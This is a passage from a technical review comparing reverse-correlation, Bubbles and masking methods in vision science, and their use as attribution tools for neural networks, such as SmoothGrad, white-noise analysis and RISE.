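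The holes blur the map twice. A hole can help by landing near a useful point as well as on it, and the map then includes the whole hole, not just its centre. Two Gaussian blurs of equal width combine into one that is 1.41 times as wide. For the second-coarsest masked band in Bonnar and colleagues' experiment, the combined blur has a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, more than a quarter of the picture's width. An eye and a mouth would run together at that width even if people had used them separately, so blur alone could produce a map like the one they described as a holistic representation of the face, in which features were not yet distinct.

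Murray and Gold suspect that Bubbles seems to need fewer trials than added noise only because of this blur, and that smooth noise might need just as few.

The three-pixel observer from the background section shows what the multiplication does. Its template is (1, 1, 0), and the difference between signals A and B is (2, 0, 2).

| | Template | A − B | Classification image | Bubbles image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
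| Pixel 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pixel 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns leave out the constants and the blur. A direct count gives the same pattern. This observer is right 100 per cent of the time when pixel 1 is visible and 50 per cent of the time when it is hidden. If each pixel is visible on a random half of the trials, accuracy is therefore 75 per cent when pixel 2 is visible, and the same when pixel 3 is visible. The formula gives these numbers when *u* is 0.75 and *v* is 0.125.

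A zero in the last column doesn't show whether the pixel is uninformative or the observer ignores it. The product can also be negative. If the observer gave pixel 3 a weight of −0.5, the Bubbles image there would be −1, meaning that showing that pixel would make errors more likely. Anyone who has the classification image and the two signals can calculate the Bubbles image for holes of any size, but the reverse calculation fails wherever the signals are the same. For a linear observer, then, a noise experiment recovers everything that a Bubbles experiment does, as well as the weights at pixels where the signals are the same.

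Gosselin and Schyns had already named the three quantities in 2002. Represented information is what a classification image recovers, available information is whatever in the stimulus distinguishes the answers, and potent information is what a Bubbles image recovers. They described potent information as the intersection of the other two but didn't define the operation. Murray and Gold's equation defines it as pixel-by-pixel multiplication, but only for a linear observer. In the vernier task, the fixed line helps people although it carries no available information, so it would be potent despite lying outside the intersection.

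Researchers still use the terms for judgements that have no correct answer. *The dual nature of the human face* describes a Bubbles experiment on what makes a computer-generated face look trustworthy or dominant. The analysis of such an experiment has to relate the masks to the judgement itself instead of its correctness. For a linear observer, comparing the masks for the two judgements of one face gives the template multiplied by that face, instead of the template multiplied by the difference between two signals. The map shows which parts of the face influenced people's judgements, but there is no ideal template to compare it with.

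Murray and Gold's equation also does not cover observers who combine features non-linearly. For example, one person might recognise a face from either eye alone, while another needs to see both. Each guesses when the evidence is insufficient.

| | Neither eye visible | One eye visible | Both eyes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either eye | 50% correct | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Needs both eyes | 50% correct | 50% correct | 100% correct |

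When the number of holes is set for 75 per cent accuracy, each person's map shows two equally bright eyes. The spots are brighter for the first person (100 per cent against 85), but an experimenter with real data would not know what brightness to expect. The experimenter can separate the two strategies by sorting the trials according to whether one eye or both were visible.

The size of the holes also affects the map. *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions* (Jalali, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated observer that needed to see two separate points. Small holes located a single useful point more precisely than large ones, but gave a weaker map when the observer needed both points, because they seldom revealed both at once.

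### A task in which the two methods disagreed

The equation assumes that the observer keeps the same template when a mask hides most of the picture. Murray and Gold tested this assumption using a task for which classification images already existed.

The task uses a Kanizsa square, in which four discs, each with a wedge cut out, mark the corners of an illusory square. People see the square's sides continue across the blank space between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and the observer says which. In a second version, all the discs face the same way, so the illusory square disappears, but the straight edges of the wedges still contain all the information needed for the task.

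Gold, Murray and colleagues (2000) had studied both versions with added noise in *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours*. Three observers completed 10,000 trials per version at 75 per cent correct. With the illusory square, the observers' maps ran along one or two vertical sides and included the blank gaps between the discs. An ideal observer would ignore the gaps, because fat and thin squares are identical there. The maps looked nearly the same when real lines crossed the gaps. With the separated corners, all three observers relied almost entirely on the top-left disc.

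Noise in the gaps influenced people's responses, which settled a dispute about why they do better with the illusory square than with separated corners. One explanation was that they use only the discs' edges in both cases but use them more efficiently when the edges belong to one shape. If that were right, noise in the gaps would have had no influence.

In Murray and Gold's Bubbles experiment, three undergraduates each completed two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials. A staircase held accuracy near 71 per cent by changing the number of holes, which averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 12. Each hole had a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a fifth of a disc's radius. With the separated corners, every observer's Bubbles image peaked at two or three discs instead of one. With the illusory square, one observer used a single disc, although everyone in the noise experiments had used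 at least one whole side.

The Bubbles images were also blank between the discs, which was inevitable because a hole over blank grey reveals only more grey. So a researcher who had only the Bubbles images would not have guessed that people use the illusory sides.

Murray and Gold then used their equation to predict, from the old classification images, the Bubbles images that the earlier observers would have produced if masks had not affected their strategy. For the separated corners, the predicted map contained only the two edges of the top-left disc, so the blur can't explain why several discs appeared in the real maps.

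The Bubbles experiment had only three observers, none of whom had done the noise experiment. However, Murray had found the same reliance on one disc in five more observers who saw the separated corners in noise. If the method made no difference, there would be a 1 in 165 chance that the three people who used several discs were exactly the three in the Bubbles experiment. The discs were white and turned by 10 degrees in the Bubbles experiment, but black and turned by 1.75 degrees in the noise experiment. These differences probably don't explain the result, because Murray had repeated the noise result with white discs and turns of up to 8 degrees. The Bubbles display was also shorter, at 200 milliseconds instead of 500, but a shorter look should make it harder to use several discs.

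### Why small fragments can change a strategy

The separated corners are redundant, since any one of them is enough to answer correctly. A person who sees the whole picture can use one corner and ignore the others. If a mask hides that corner, it makes sense to use another.

Suppose two observers can attend to only one corner at a time, and both use the top-left one whenever they can see it. If the mask hides that corner, the first observer guesses and the second switches to any visible corner. The experimenter sets the number of holes in the mask so that each observer is correct 75 per cent of the time.

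| | Always top left | Switches when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Corner used in the whole picture | top left | top left |
| How often each corner has to be visible | 50% of trials | 16% of trials |
| Accuracy when the top-left corner is visible | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy when some other corner is visible | 75% | 100% |

The second observer's Bubbles image has four equally bright corners, although this observer uses only one of them when the whole picture is visible. An observer who switches between corners can also manage with far fewer holes than one who doesn't. The image correctly shows what helped during the experiment, but it doesn't show what the observer does with a complete picture.

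Murray and Gold cite earlier evidence of such switching. Schwartz, Bayer and Pelli found in 1998 that the regions people used to identify a face depended on which ones the noise covered.

The same thing can happen with frequency bands. Studies of letter recognition had found that people use only a narrow band of detail in a complete letter, but can use whichever band remains when the experimenter removes the others. Bonnar and colleagues argued that their procedure did not favour any scale, because a person who needed fine detail would keep making errors until the computer added enough holes to the finest band. That protects against missing a band that people need, but not against including bands that they would ignore if they could see the whole face.

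Gosselin and Schyns anticipated the general worry and tested for it in their original Bubbles study. They compared how well people did with whole faces, with only the parts Bubbles had marked as useful, and with only the remaining parts. Over a range of display times, people did about as well with the useful parts as with the whole face, and much worse with the remaining parts. Gosselin and Schyns concluded that the useful parts were the ones people use in whole faces.

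The observer who switches corners would pass this test too. The "useful" picture would contain all four corners, and the observer would be as accurate with it as with the whole picture, even though three of the corners normally play no part. The comparison also favoured the partial faces, because Gosselin and Schyns had equalised the total contrast energy of the pictures. A partial face had all its contrast in the useful parts, while a whole face spread the same amount over everything. People did slightly better with the partial faces, which Gosselin and Schyns attributed to this difference. If local contrast had been the same in both, people might have done worse with the partial faces, perhaps much worse. The test does show that the marked parts are sufficient for good performance and the others much less so.

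### The reply and the rejoinder

Gosselin and Schyns answered in *No troubles with bubbles*, and Murray and Gold responded in the same volume of *Vision Research*. The first disagreement was about the linear model, which Gosselin and Schyns considered too narrow to set standards for research on how people categorise what they see. Murray and Gold replied that many non-linear observers behave almost linearly over a small range of stimuli. They added that their equation holds for any description of the image, whether in pixels or frequency bands, as long as the decision is a weighted sum of the quantities in that description.

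The second part of this answer is better than the first. Faint noise keeps stimuli within a small range, but a mask that hides most of a face does not, so an observer who is nearly linear in a noise experiment may be far from linear in a Bubbles experiment. Gosselin and Schyns were right that the equation can't be taken as a description of how people recognise faces. But rejecting it also weakens their own rule that potent information is the intersection of represented and available information. That rule follows from the linear model and can fail without it, as the vernier example shows.

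Gosselin and Schyns also argued that a Bubbles image does contain the template. If the holes are one pixel wide, the blur disappears, and dividing the map by the difference between the signals leaves the template. For the three-pixel observer, ignoring constants, this means dividing (2, 0, 0) by (2, 0, 2). The result is correct for pixel 1, which gets 1, and for pixel 3, which gets 0. But pixel 2 gets 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the observer's weight of 1 there can't be recovered.

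They regarded such places as uninteresting exceptions, but people often use them, as with the blank gaps in the Kanizsa square. The division is also unreliable where the signals are nearly the same, because dividing by a small number magnifies the random error in the map. Dividing by 0.01, for example, turns an error of 0.01 into an error of 1. Also, no Bubbles experiment had used single-pixel holes. Murray and Gold accepted that a calculation could undo the blur from larger holes, though fine details would come out noisy. Their claim that a Bubbles image doesn't fully determine the template still holds after this exchange.

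The argument about strategy is harder to settle. Gosselin and Schyns ran a face identification task with both methods and found roughly similar strategies. Murray and Gold objected that Gosselin and Schyns had pooled the noise for each response. With many faces and only two responses, an observer probably has a separate template for each face, so the experimenter has to compute a classification image for each combination of face and response. Murray and Gold also pointed out that similar results in one task can't show that masks never change a strategy, and that masks had already changed it in the Kanizsa experiment. According to the rejoinder, Gosselin and Schyns did not discuss that experiment as evidence about strategy. They excluded it from the argument about templates because its signals are identical at too many pixels.

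Gosselin and Schyns noted that people often see partly hidden objects in everyday life, so a mask need not be unnatural. Murray and Gold thought the analogy was strained, because an object in front of a face usually hides one large, continuous part, and people rarely have to identify a face through 25 small holes.

The reply also reported an experiment with faces, in which the contrast energy people needed fell linearly as the number of holes increased. Gosselin and Schyns took this as a sign that people's strategy stayed the same. Murray and Gold found this interpretation plausible but noted that nobody had derived it from a model. A more serious problem was that the experiment used between 400 and 700 very small holes, while earlier studies had used about 25 larger ones. With hundreds of tiny holes, some of every feature is visible on every trial, so the observer has little reason to switch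 strategies. In the extreme case, adding holes only raises the contrast of the picture. The result is therefore good evidence about tiny holes, but only weak evidence about the method as researchers had been using it.

Murray and Gold proved that a classification image contains more information about a linear observer than a Bubbles image does, and their experiment is strong evidence that masks can change what information people use. They did not show that masks had this effect in the published face studies. Gosselin and Schyns gave some reason to think that people use similar strategies with faces under both methods, but not enough to assume the same for a new task. Murray and Gold consider Bubbles adequate if the researcher only wants to know which visible parts help people answer correctly, and remembers that the masks may have changed their strategy. To learn how people process the whole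 picture, the researcher needs to support the Bubbles image with a test that shows the whole picture.

### Milder masks

Murray and Gold proposed a remedy that keeps the whole picture visible, so the observer would have no missing parts to work around. The computer would multiply every pixel by a random number from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, instead of multiplying most pixels by 0 and a few by 1. Each pixel's contrast would then be slightly higher or lower than usual. For a linear observer, the resulting map contains the same information as an ordinary Bubbles image. Murray later listed a variant with multiplicative noise among the main developments in classification image methods.

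The mild version needs many more trials, though. For a linear observer at a fixed accuracy, the correlation between the mask at some point and a correct answer is proportional to the mask's standard deviation divided by its mean. That ratio is 1 for a mask that shows each point half the time, but 0.1 for the proposed noise. The number of trials needed for an equally clear map is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio, so the mild mask needs about 100 times as many. A standard deviation of 0.3 would reduce this to about 11 times as many, but would disturb the picture more visibly. The number of tiny holes involves a similar trade-off between leaving the picture intact and getting a clear map quickly.

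### Which method changes the strategy?

The two methods disagree in the Kanizsa experiments, but that alone doesn't show which one changed people's behaviour. Murray and Gold thought the masks did. They argued that people always have internal noise, so adding noise to the picture doesn't create a new kind of task. They also pointed out that the contrast energy people need rises almost linearly with the noise's power in almost every task tested, including the one with fat and thin squares.

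A straight line implies constant efficiency. An observer who used three equally informative corners in a clear picture but only one in heavy noise would become a third as efficient, and the line would bend. This supports Murray and Gold, but it can't detect changes that leave efficiency the same, such as a switch from the top-left corner to the bottom-right one.

Later work has weakened the assumption about noise. *Adding temporally localized noise can enhance the contribution of target knowledge* cites evidence that noise may change how people process a target when the two appear at the same time and place. For example, people may recognise a pattern where they would otherwise only detect that something was there. Continuous noise over the full screen did not seem to have this effect. Gold and colleagues used noise that may have this effect, since it covered the stimulus and appeared with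 it for half a second. Classification images therefore also need checking against performance without noise, although noise at least leaves every part of the picture available.

There is also evidence in favour of Bubbles. In *When less is more*, Royer, Blais and colleagues (2015) measured how well people process whole faces and how many holes in a mask they needed to recognise a face behind it. People who were better at processing whole faces needed fewer holes (*r* = −0.79), and the correlation was still −0.72 after the researchers controlled for general visual and cognitive ability. They concluded that hiding much of a face has little effect on the mechanisms people use to process it.

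The correlation is strong evidence that both tasks draw on a common ability with faces, but weaker evidence that people use the same regions in both. A person who remembers every feature of a face well would do well with the whole face and also need few holes, because almost any visible feature would be enough. That person might still look mainly at the eyes when the whole face is visible.

Jalali and colleagues ran into the problem using tennis videos instead of the usual laboratory stimuli. They showed 30 people, half tennis players and half novices, videos of an opponent hitting a ball and asked which way the shot would go. Some masks revealed random moments of the video, some revealed random places, and others revealed random places for a short time. The first two kinds gave sensible results. The useful moments ran from about 0.05 seconds before the racquet hit the ball to 0.1 seconds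 after, and the useful region for ground strokes covered the racquet, the arm and the opponent's head.

The head may be useful because players follow the ball with their eyes after hitting it. But Jalali and colleagues could not tell whether people would use this cue if they could see the ball's path clearly. They concluded that Bubbles shows only which information people use during a Bubbles experiment.

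Masks that varied in both place and time produced a stranger result. In the ground-stroke videos, the map marked a region as useful from about 0.6 to 0.1 seconds before the racquet met the ball. For most of that time the region showed only a plain blue backdrop, because the player had not yet reached it. Jalali and colleagues could not rule out a subtle cue in the videos, but they suspected that a hole that opens early attracts attention to its position, so the viewer is already looking in the right place if another opens there when the ball arrives. The early hole would then help people answer correctly without revealing anything about the shot.

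## Adding noise to a network's input

A person's strategy can change over thousands of trials because of practice, boredom or a hole in the mask that attracts attention. A trained network's weights stay fixed during testing, so every trial tests the same observer.

### Running the procedure on a classifier

The experimenter picks an image *x* and a class, adds Gaussian noise *n* to the image, and records the network's score for that class, *g*(*x* + *n*). After many repetitions with fresh noise, the map's value at pixel *i* is

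*M*ᵢ = average of [*n*ᵢ × (*g*(*x* + *n*) − *ḡ*)] ÷ σ²,

where *ḡ* is the mean score and σ² is the variance of the noise at each pixel. The value is positive if extra light at that pixel tended to raise the score. Subtracting the mean score barely affects the expected map, because the noise averages zero, but it reduces the random error. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such estimators, recommends this correction.

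With a graded score, the experimenter doesn't need the network to make mistakes, because noise can change the score without changing the answer. Raw scores are better than probabilities here, because when a two-class network gives one class a probability of 99.9 per cent, a small change in the difference between its raw scores changes that probability by only about a thousandth as much.

Networks usually have no internal noise either. Exceptions include networks that switch off random units while running and chatbots that choose their words partly at random. For these, the experimenter can use a double pass.

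The template from the section on classification images, spread evenly over 4,096 pixels, shows how much these differences save:

| What the experimenter uses | Images needed |
|---|---|
| A person's answers, with half the variance from internal noise | 320,000 |
| A network's answers, without internal noise | 160,000 |
| A network's graded score, correlated with the noise | 102,000 |
| A network's graded score, fitted by regression | 4,097 |
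| The gradient, computed from the network's weights | 1 |

The first three rows give the number of images needed to put each weight five standard errors above zero. The methods in the last two rows recover the template exactly, but only because this observer is linear. Its score depends on 4,096 weights and a constant, so 4,097 noisy images provide enough equations to solve for them.

### What the map estimates when the network is not linear

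The gradient, written ∇*g*, is a list of slopes, one per pixel, that describes how fast the score rises as each pixel gets lighter. A linear observer's gradient is its template, whatever the image. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, and the noise procedure estimates its average around *x*:

E[*n* *g*(*x* + *n*)] = σ² E[∇*g*(*x* + *n*)],

where E is the average over the noise. Statisticians call this Stein's lemma. To derive it for one pixel, start from the Gaussian density *p*(*n*), which is proportional to exp(−*n*²/2σ²). Its slope is *p*′(*n*) = −*n* *p*(*n*)/σ², so *n* *p*(*n*) can be replaced by −σ²*p*′(*n*). Integrating by parts then moves the derivative from the density to the score:

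∫ *n* *p*(*n*) *g*(*x* + *n*) d*n* = −σ² ∫ *p*′(*n*) *g*(*x* + *n*) d*n* = σ² ∫ *p*(*n*) *g*′(*x* + *n*) d*n*.

The boundary term is zero because the density falls to zero faster than any ordinary score grows. When there are many pixels, the same steps apply to each pixel with the others held fixed.

A score *g* might be 0 when a pixel's value *x* is negative and equal *x* when it is positive. At *x* = 0, noise moves the pixel to the flat side half the time and to the side with slope 1 the rest of the time, so the average slope is ½. On the left side of the identity, *n* × *g* is 0 on half the trials and *n*² on the rest, so it averages σ²/2. Dividing by σ² gives ½ again.

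The identity also shows what a classification image means for a non-linear observer. Let *g* be the probability that the observer answers "X" to a given image, and let *P* be the average of *g* over the noise. In an experiment that adds noise to a single image, the average noise on "X" trials minus the average noise on "Y" trials equals σ²∇*P* ÷ [*P*(1 − *P*)]. This holds for people too, with or without internal noise. Because the map averages the slopes of *g*, slopes that point in opposite directions on different trials cancel. This is why uncertainty about the position of fine stripes left a blank map.

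### SmoothGrad

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute the gradients directly, using backpropagation, the algorithm that trains networks, to get them for every pixel of an image in one pass. The resulting maps look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) investigated why in *SmoothGrad*. They gradually altered a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradients at a single pixel changed sharply.

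Their remedy was to make many noisy copies of the photograph, compute the gradient for each and average the results. For Inception, a network that classifies photographs, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the right-hand side of the identity, and correlating the noise with the score estimates the left. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that SmoothGrad also converges to the same map as a linear model fitted to the scores of noisy images. In its bounds, the number of samples sufficient for SmoothGrad grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, *d*, while the number sufficient for the linear fit grows with *d* log *d*. The extra factor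 of *d* is 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. In the paper's experiments both methods settled after about 100 samples, but those networks had at most 15 inputs, and 100 samples cannot determine the 150,528 weights of a linear model fitted to such a photograph.

Averaging gradients usually works better than correlating noise with the network's answers if the experimenter has the weights and the score changes smoothly. It fails when the network gives only a label such as "cat" or "dog", because the label is constant except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Correlating still works in that case. It also suits networks the experimenter can query but not inspect, and studies that need the same analysis for people and networks. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* shows that averaging gradients can be noisier than correlating when the score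 has many fine ripples, because its slopes are then steep and keep changing sign.

The map depends on the amount of noise, since more noise averages the slopes over a wider range of images. Smilkov and colleagues chose the amount by eye because they had no correct map for comparison. Users still set it by hand or by a rule of thumb, according to *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

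The original gradient is exact, so smoothing the map does not make it a more accurate measurement of that gradient. If the network does respond to scattered pixels, averaging may hide that. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad to smooth its own maps, still treats the question as open. Comparing maps made at several noise levels would at least show which features appear regardless of the level chosen.

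### Maps from pure noise

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Ali Borji and Sikun Lin used noise alone, without an original image. They trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. It classified 99.2 per cent of test digits correctly. They then gave it a million images of white noise, most of which it classified as 8, and averaged the images assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and they began to look like digits after about 10,000 images.

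Borji and Lin measured how much information the maps contained by using them as templates, giving each test digit the label of the map that matched it best. They compared the results with logistic regression, a linear classifier whose noise maps did not look like digits.

| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network's noise maps | 25.8% |
| Logistic regression's noise maps | 47.6% |
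| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10 per cent. The maps that looked less like digits were much better at classifying them. A good template emphasises the features that separate a digit from the other nine, and these need not look like the digit.

Borji and Lin also tested the method on a cue they had planted. They put a small x in the top-left corner of half the training zeros and relabelled those images as ones. The network learned to classify any zero with the x as a one, and its noise maps had a strong spot in that corner. This is better evidence for the method than the digit-like maps, because the experimenters knew what the network was using. The average gradient over the training images showed the planted marks only faintly. One likely reason is that the network was already nearly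 certain about clear digits, so small changes to them had little effect.

The method did much less well with networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ResNet-152 put none of a million noise images in 564 of the classes, so those classes had no map. Templates made from the other maps classified about 90 of 50,000 photographs correctly (0.18 per cent), when guessing would get 50. Two other networks put all the noise in a single class. Borji and Lin built the noise images from patterns found in small photographs instead of using white noise, and showed them at 32 by 32 pixels to networks trained on images of 224 by 224. An empty class is therefore no evidence that a network cannot recognise the object.

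### Do digit-like maps show human-like processing?

Borji and Lin suggested that convolutional networks may extract features as people do, since the maps from logistic regression and two other kinds of network did not resemble digits. But when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its maps did not resemble the classes, which counts against their suggestion. They thought the digits might be better aligned than the objects in the photographs, and that this might explain the result. If so, whether a map resembles its class depends partly on the dataset.

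The type of network mattered too, because only the convolutional network gave digit-like maps for the same digits. But convolution itself may explain that, since using the same filters everywhere and pooling neighbouring responses should make the slopes at nearby pixels more alike. A smoother map is easier to read as a digit.

The larger problem is that the study did not measure human templates. A map that a person can recognise is different from a map of what a person uses, which for faces was mostly the eyes and eyebrows. Song and colleagues measured maps for both people and networks, and only some of the convolutional networks had maps like people's, so convolution alone does not make a network's template human-like.

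### Noise that stays closer to real images

White noise contains only a trace of any particular object. In a 784-pixel image, the size of an MNIST digit, a given template accounts for on average 1/784 of the noise's energy. This doesn't matter for a linear observer, because its gradient is the same everywhere. But a deep network's gradient on noise images may be almost unrelated to its gradient on photographs, because the network was never trained on noise.

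Noise can change a network's output as well as weaken it. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) gradually added noise to photographs shown to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and recorded which absent objects appeared in the answers. After 100 steps of added noise, the vast majority of these objects were ones that had not appeared in the models' answers about the clear photographs.

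The simplest remedy is to add mild noise to a real image. The map then describes the network's behaviour near that image, so the experimenter has to repeat the procedure on other images to see whether the results are similar. Averaging the maps makes sense for aligned faces, but not for horses that appear in different places.

Another remedy is to build the noise from patterns that are common in real images. Borji and Lin described the training digits as sums of 960 small striped patches, found the 250 combinations that accounted for 96.1 per cent of the variation, and mixed those at random. Accuracy with the resulting templates rose from 25.8 to 35.5 per cent for digits, but fell from 23.7 to 21.7 per cent for CIFAR-10. Vision scientists also design noise so that experiments with people need fewer trials, as *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments* (Duwell and Greenberg,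 2026) describes.

Structured noise biases the map toward its own structure. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the raw correlation estimates Σ times the average gradient, so patterns that vary more in the noise look more important. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ corrects this for low-pass noise, but Σ has no inverse when the noise is made from 250 patterns in a 784-pixel image. The experiment also cannot detect a cue that lies outside those patterns.

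Borji and Lin went further by using a generator trained just enough to produce faint digits, and about 100 images were then enough for a map. However, a digit-like average reveals less about the classifier as the noise gets closer to real digits. If the generator made perfect digits and the classifier never erred, the average image labelled "3" would be an average 3, whichever strokes the classifier used.

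Correlating the responses with the generator's settings, instead of averaging its pictures, avoids this problem. Daube and colleagues did this with a model that builds realistic faces from separate numbers for three-dimensional shape and surface texture. They trained five networks on about 3 million of these faces, then fitted a linear model that predicted each participant's similarity ratings from each network's activity. The best predictor was a network trained to reconstruct the front view of a face seen from any angle. Its predictions depended on the same features of face shape as people's ratings did. A standard statistical compression of the raw pixels predicted the ratings almost as well, so much of the agreement did not require a deep network. Because the researchers fitted the predictions to human ratings, the results show what a person's judgements have in common with the network's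 activity, not how the network would judge the faces by itself.

*Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) uses the gradient version of this approach, ranking a generator's settings, which control attributes such as shape and thickness, by the average slope of the classifier's score for the true class. Both versions can find only what the generator can vary, so a face generator that never produces watermarks cannot reveal that a network relies on them.

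### Averages for single units

Physiologists use the same procedure on single neurons. They show an animal random patterns, record when a neuron fires, and average the patterns that came just before each spike to get the spike-triggered average. A unit in a network has a graded activation instead of spikes, so the experimenter averages the noise images, weighting each by the activation it produced.

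If a unit's response rises with the dot product of the image and a filter *k*, its spike-triggered average in white Gaussian noise is proportional to *k*, just as a linear observer's classification image is proportional to its template. An energy unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative, so the two cancel in the average and the method fails. For such a unit in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), the average had a correlation of only 0.061 with the true filter. Spike-triggered covariance, the counterpart of second-order analysis, recovered the filter with a correlation of 0.989.

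Borji and Lin used a million noise patterns to compute averages for units in several layers. In the first layer, the averages matched the trained filters, which is a useful check on the method, although the filters can be read directly from the weights. Deeper units have no single filter to compare with, and the result is the average slope of the unit's response over noise images. Some units in the CIFAR-10 network gave no usable result with the usual activation function, which outputs zero for any negative sum, so Borji and Lin replaced it, and the averages for that network describe the altered version.

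### Recent work on vision and vision-language models

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, used white noise to study DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, networks that learn from images without labels. They averaged the networks' internal responses to noise, whereas reverse correlation averages the noise itself. In the last block of layers, 22 per cent of DINO's response was the same for every noise image, compared with 76 per cent for DINOv2 and 95 per cent for DINOv3. A classification image could not have revealed this constant part of the response, because it does not correlate with the noise.

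The constant part formed smooth patterns across the image and interfered with a method that finds objects by grouping similar patches. When the researchers scaled down the directions that carried it, the method's success on one set of photographs rose from 47.7 to 65.4 per cent for a medium-sized DINOv2 and from 42.5 to 68.1 per cent for the corresponding DINOv3. Scaling down the same number of random directions did not help. By training otherwise identical networks, they traced the effect to a training objective that makes a network predict hidden patches from visible ones.

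Lin and colleagues compare this to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces and other meaningful things in random patterns. The comparison is loose, because the networks' patterns were gradients, grids and waves, not objects. When they added DINOv3's pattern to DINO's responses, object discovery fell. It fell as much when they shuffled the pattern's positions, so the harm came from how much of the response the pattern took up, not from its shape.

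*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more traditional experiment, treating vision-language models as observers and asking them about patches of filtered noise at different contrasts and levels of detail. This tests which patterns a model can detect, but not which pixels determine its answer to a question about a photograph.

Reverse correlation could address that question even for a model that returns only text. It would be slow and expensive for an even template of 4,096 pixels, which would take 160,000 queries. By the same calculation, noise on an 8 by 8 grid would take about 2,500 queries, or more if the model's words are sampled at random.

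## Hiding and revealing image regions for a network

An experimenter can hide parts of a photograph from the network, as Bubbles does with people, instead of adding noise. In the simplest version, the experimenter runs the network on the whole photograph, runs it again with one region covered, and subtracts the second score from the first.

In a linear network, hiding a region has the same effect on the score whatever else is hidden. If hidden pixels are set to zero, the score falls by the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over the region's pixels. This is the template multiplied by the image, which a Bubbles experiment also recovers for a judgement about a single face. Two methods that use the same fill can therefore disagree only because of blur, sampling error or the way the network combines regions.

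### The sliding square

Zeiler and Fergus made their occlusion map by running the network once for each position of a grey square and plotting the probability of the correct class. Subtracting each probability from the one for the uncovered picture gives a map of importance. A negative value means that covering the region raised the probability, which can happen when the square hides a dog and the experimenter is recording the probability of "cat".

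The map also depends on which output the experimenter records. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest response in the network's last convolutional layer came from lettering on a car, but the class score depended most on the wheel.

The size of the square is a matter of judgement. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a popular gradient-based map, compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. That choice was based on how the map looks, which may have little to do with the size of the features the network uses.

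Some versions rescale the result. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) assigns each proportional drop in the score to the hidden pixels, adds up these values over all the masks, and divides by the total. Every map then sums to 1, even if covering the picture hardly changed the score, so the original numbers are worth keeping.

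### Random masks and the Bubbles ratio

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE* (randomized input sampling for explanation), replaced the single square with random masks that hide many regions at once. Their method fills a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, each equally likely. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells, and cuts out a 224 by 224 piece at a random position. Multiplying the photograph by this mask leaves some areas intact and fades others to zero. The coarse grid limits the number of possible masks, and the smooth edges avoid sharp borders that might themselves affect the score.

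The network then gives a class probability *f*ₖ for each masked picture. With *N* masks, where *M*ₖ is the visibility of a given point in mask *k* and E[*M*] is its expected visibility, the two maps are

RISE: *S* = (*f*₁*M*₁ + … + *f*ₙ*M*ₙ) ÷ (*N* × E[*M*]),

Bubbles: *B* = (*c*₁*M*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*M*ₙ) ÷ (*M*₁ + … + *M*ₙ),

where *n* = *N*, and *c* is 1 if the observer was correct and 0 otherwise. The numerators are the same apart from the use of a probability in place of a right or wrong answer. *B* is the proportion correct when a point was visible, and *S* is the mean probability when it was visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this reading of *S* is exact only if one ignores the masks' smooth edges.

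The denominators differ slightly, and the Bubbles version is better. With 4,000 masks, a point that is visible half the time appears in about 2,000 of them, give or take 32. If a network's score never changed, the Bubbles ratio would give a flat map, but values in the RISE map would typically be off by about 1.6 per cent. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the background noise in some of their maps partly to the limited number of masks. Dividing by each point's actual visibility would remove some of that noise without requiring more masks.

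The experiments around the two formulas differ more:

| | Bubbles, in the face experiment | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures behind each map | 20 faces, pooled | one photograph |
| What the experimenter records | correct or incorrect | probability of a chosen class |
| Amount visible | adjusted to keep people 75% correct | half on average |
| Spatial scale | five frequency bands, masked separately | one grid, with coarse and fine detail together |

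Bubbles can also produce a map for a single photograph, but doing so with people takes many trials. For *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) made 50 masked versions of each of 40 pictures and needed about 36,000 trials.

Recording the probability of a class lets the experimenter investigate wrong answers. ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, detected a cow in a picture of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep.

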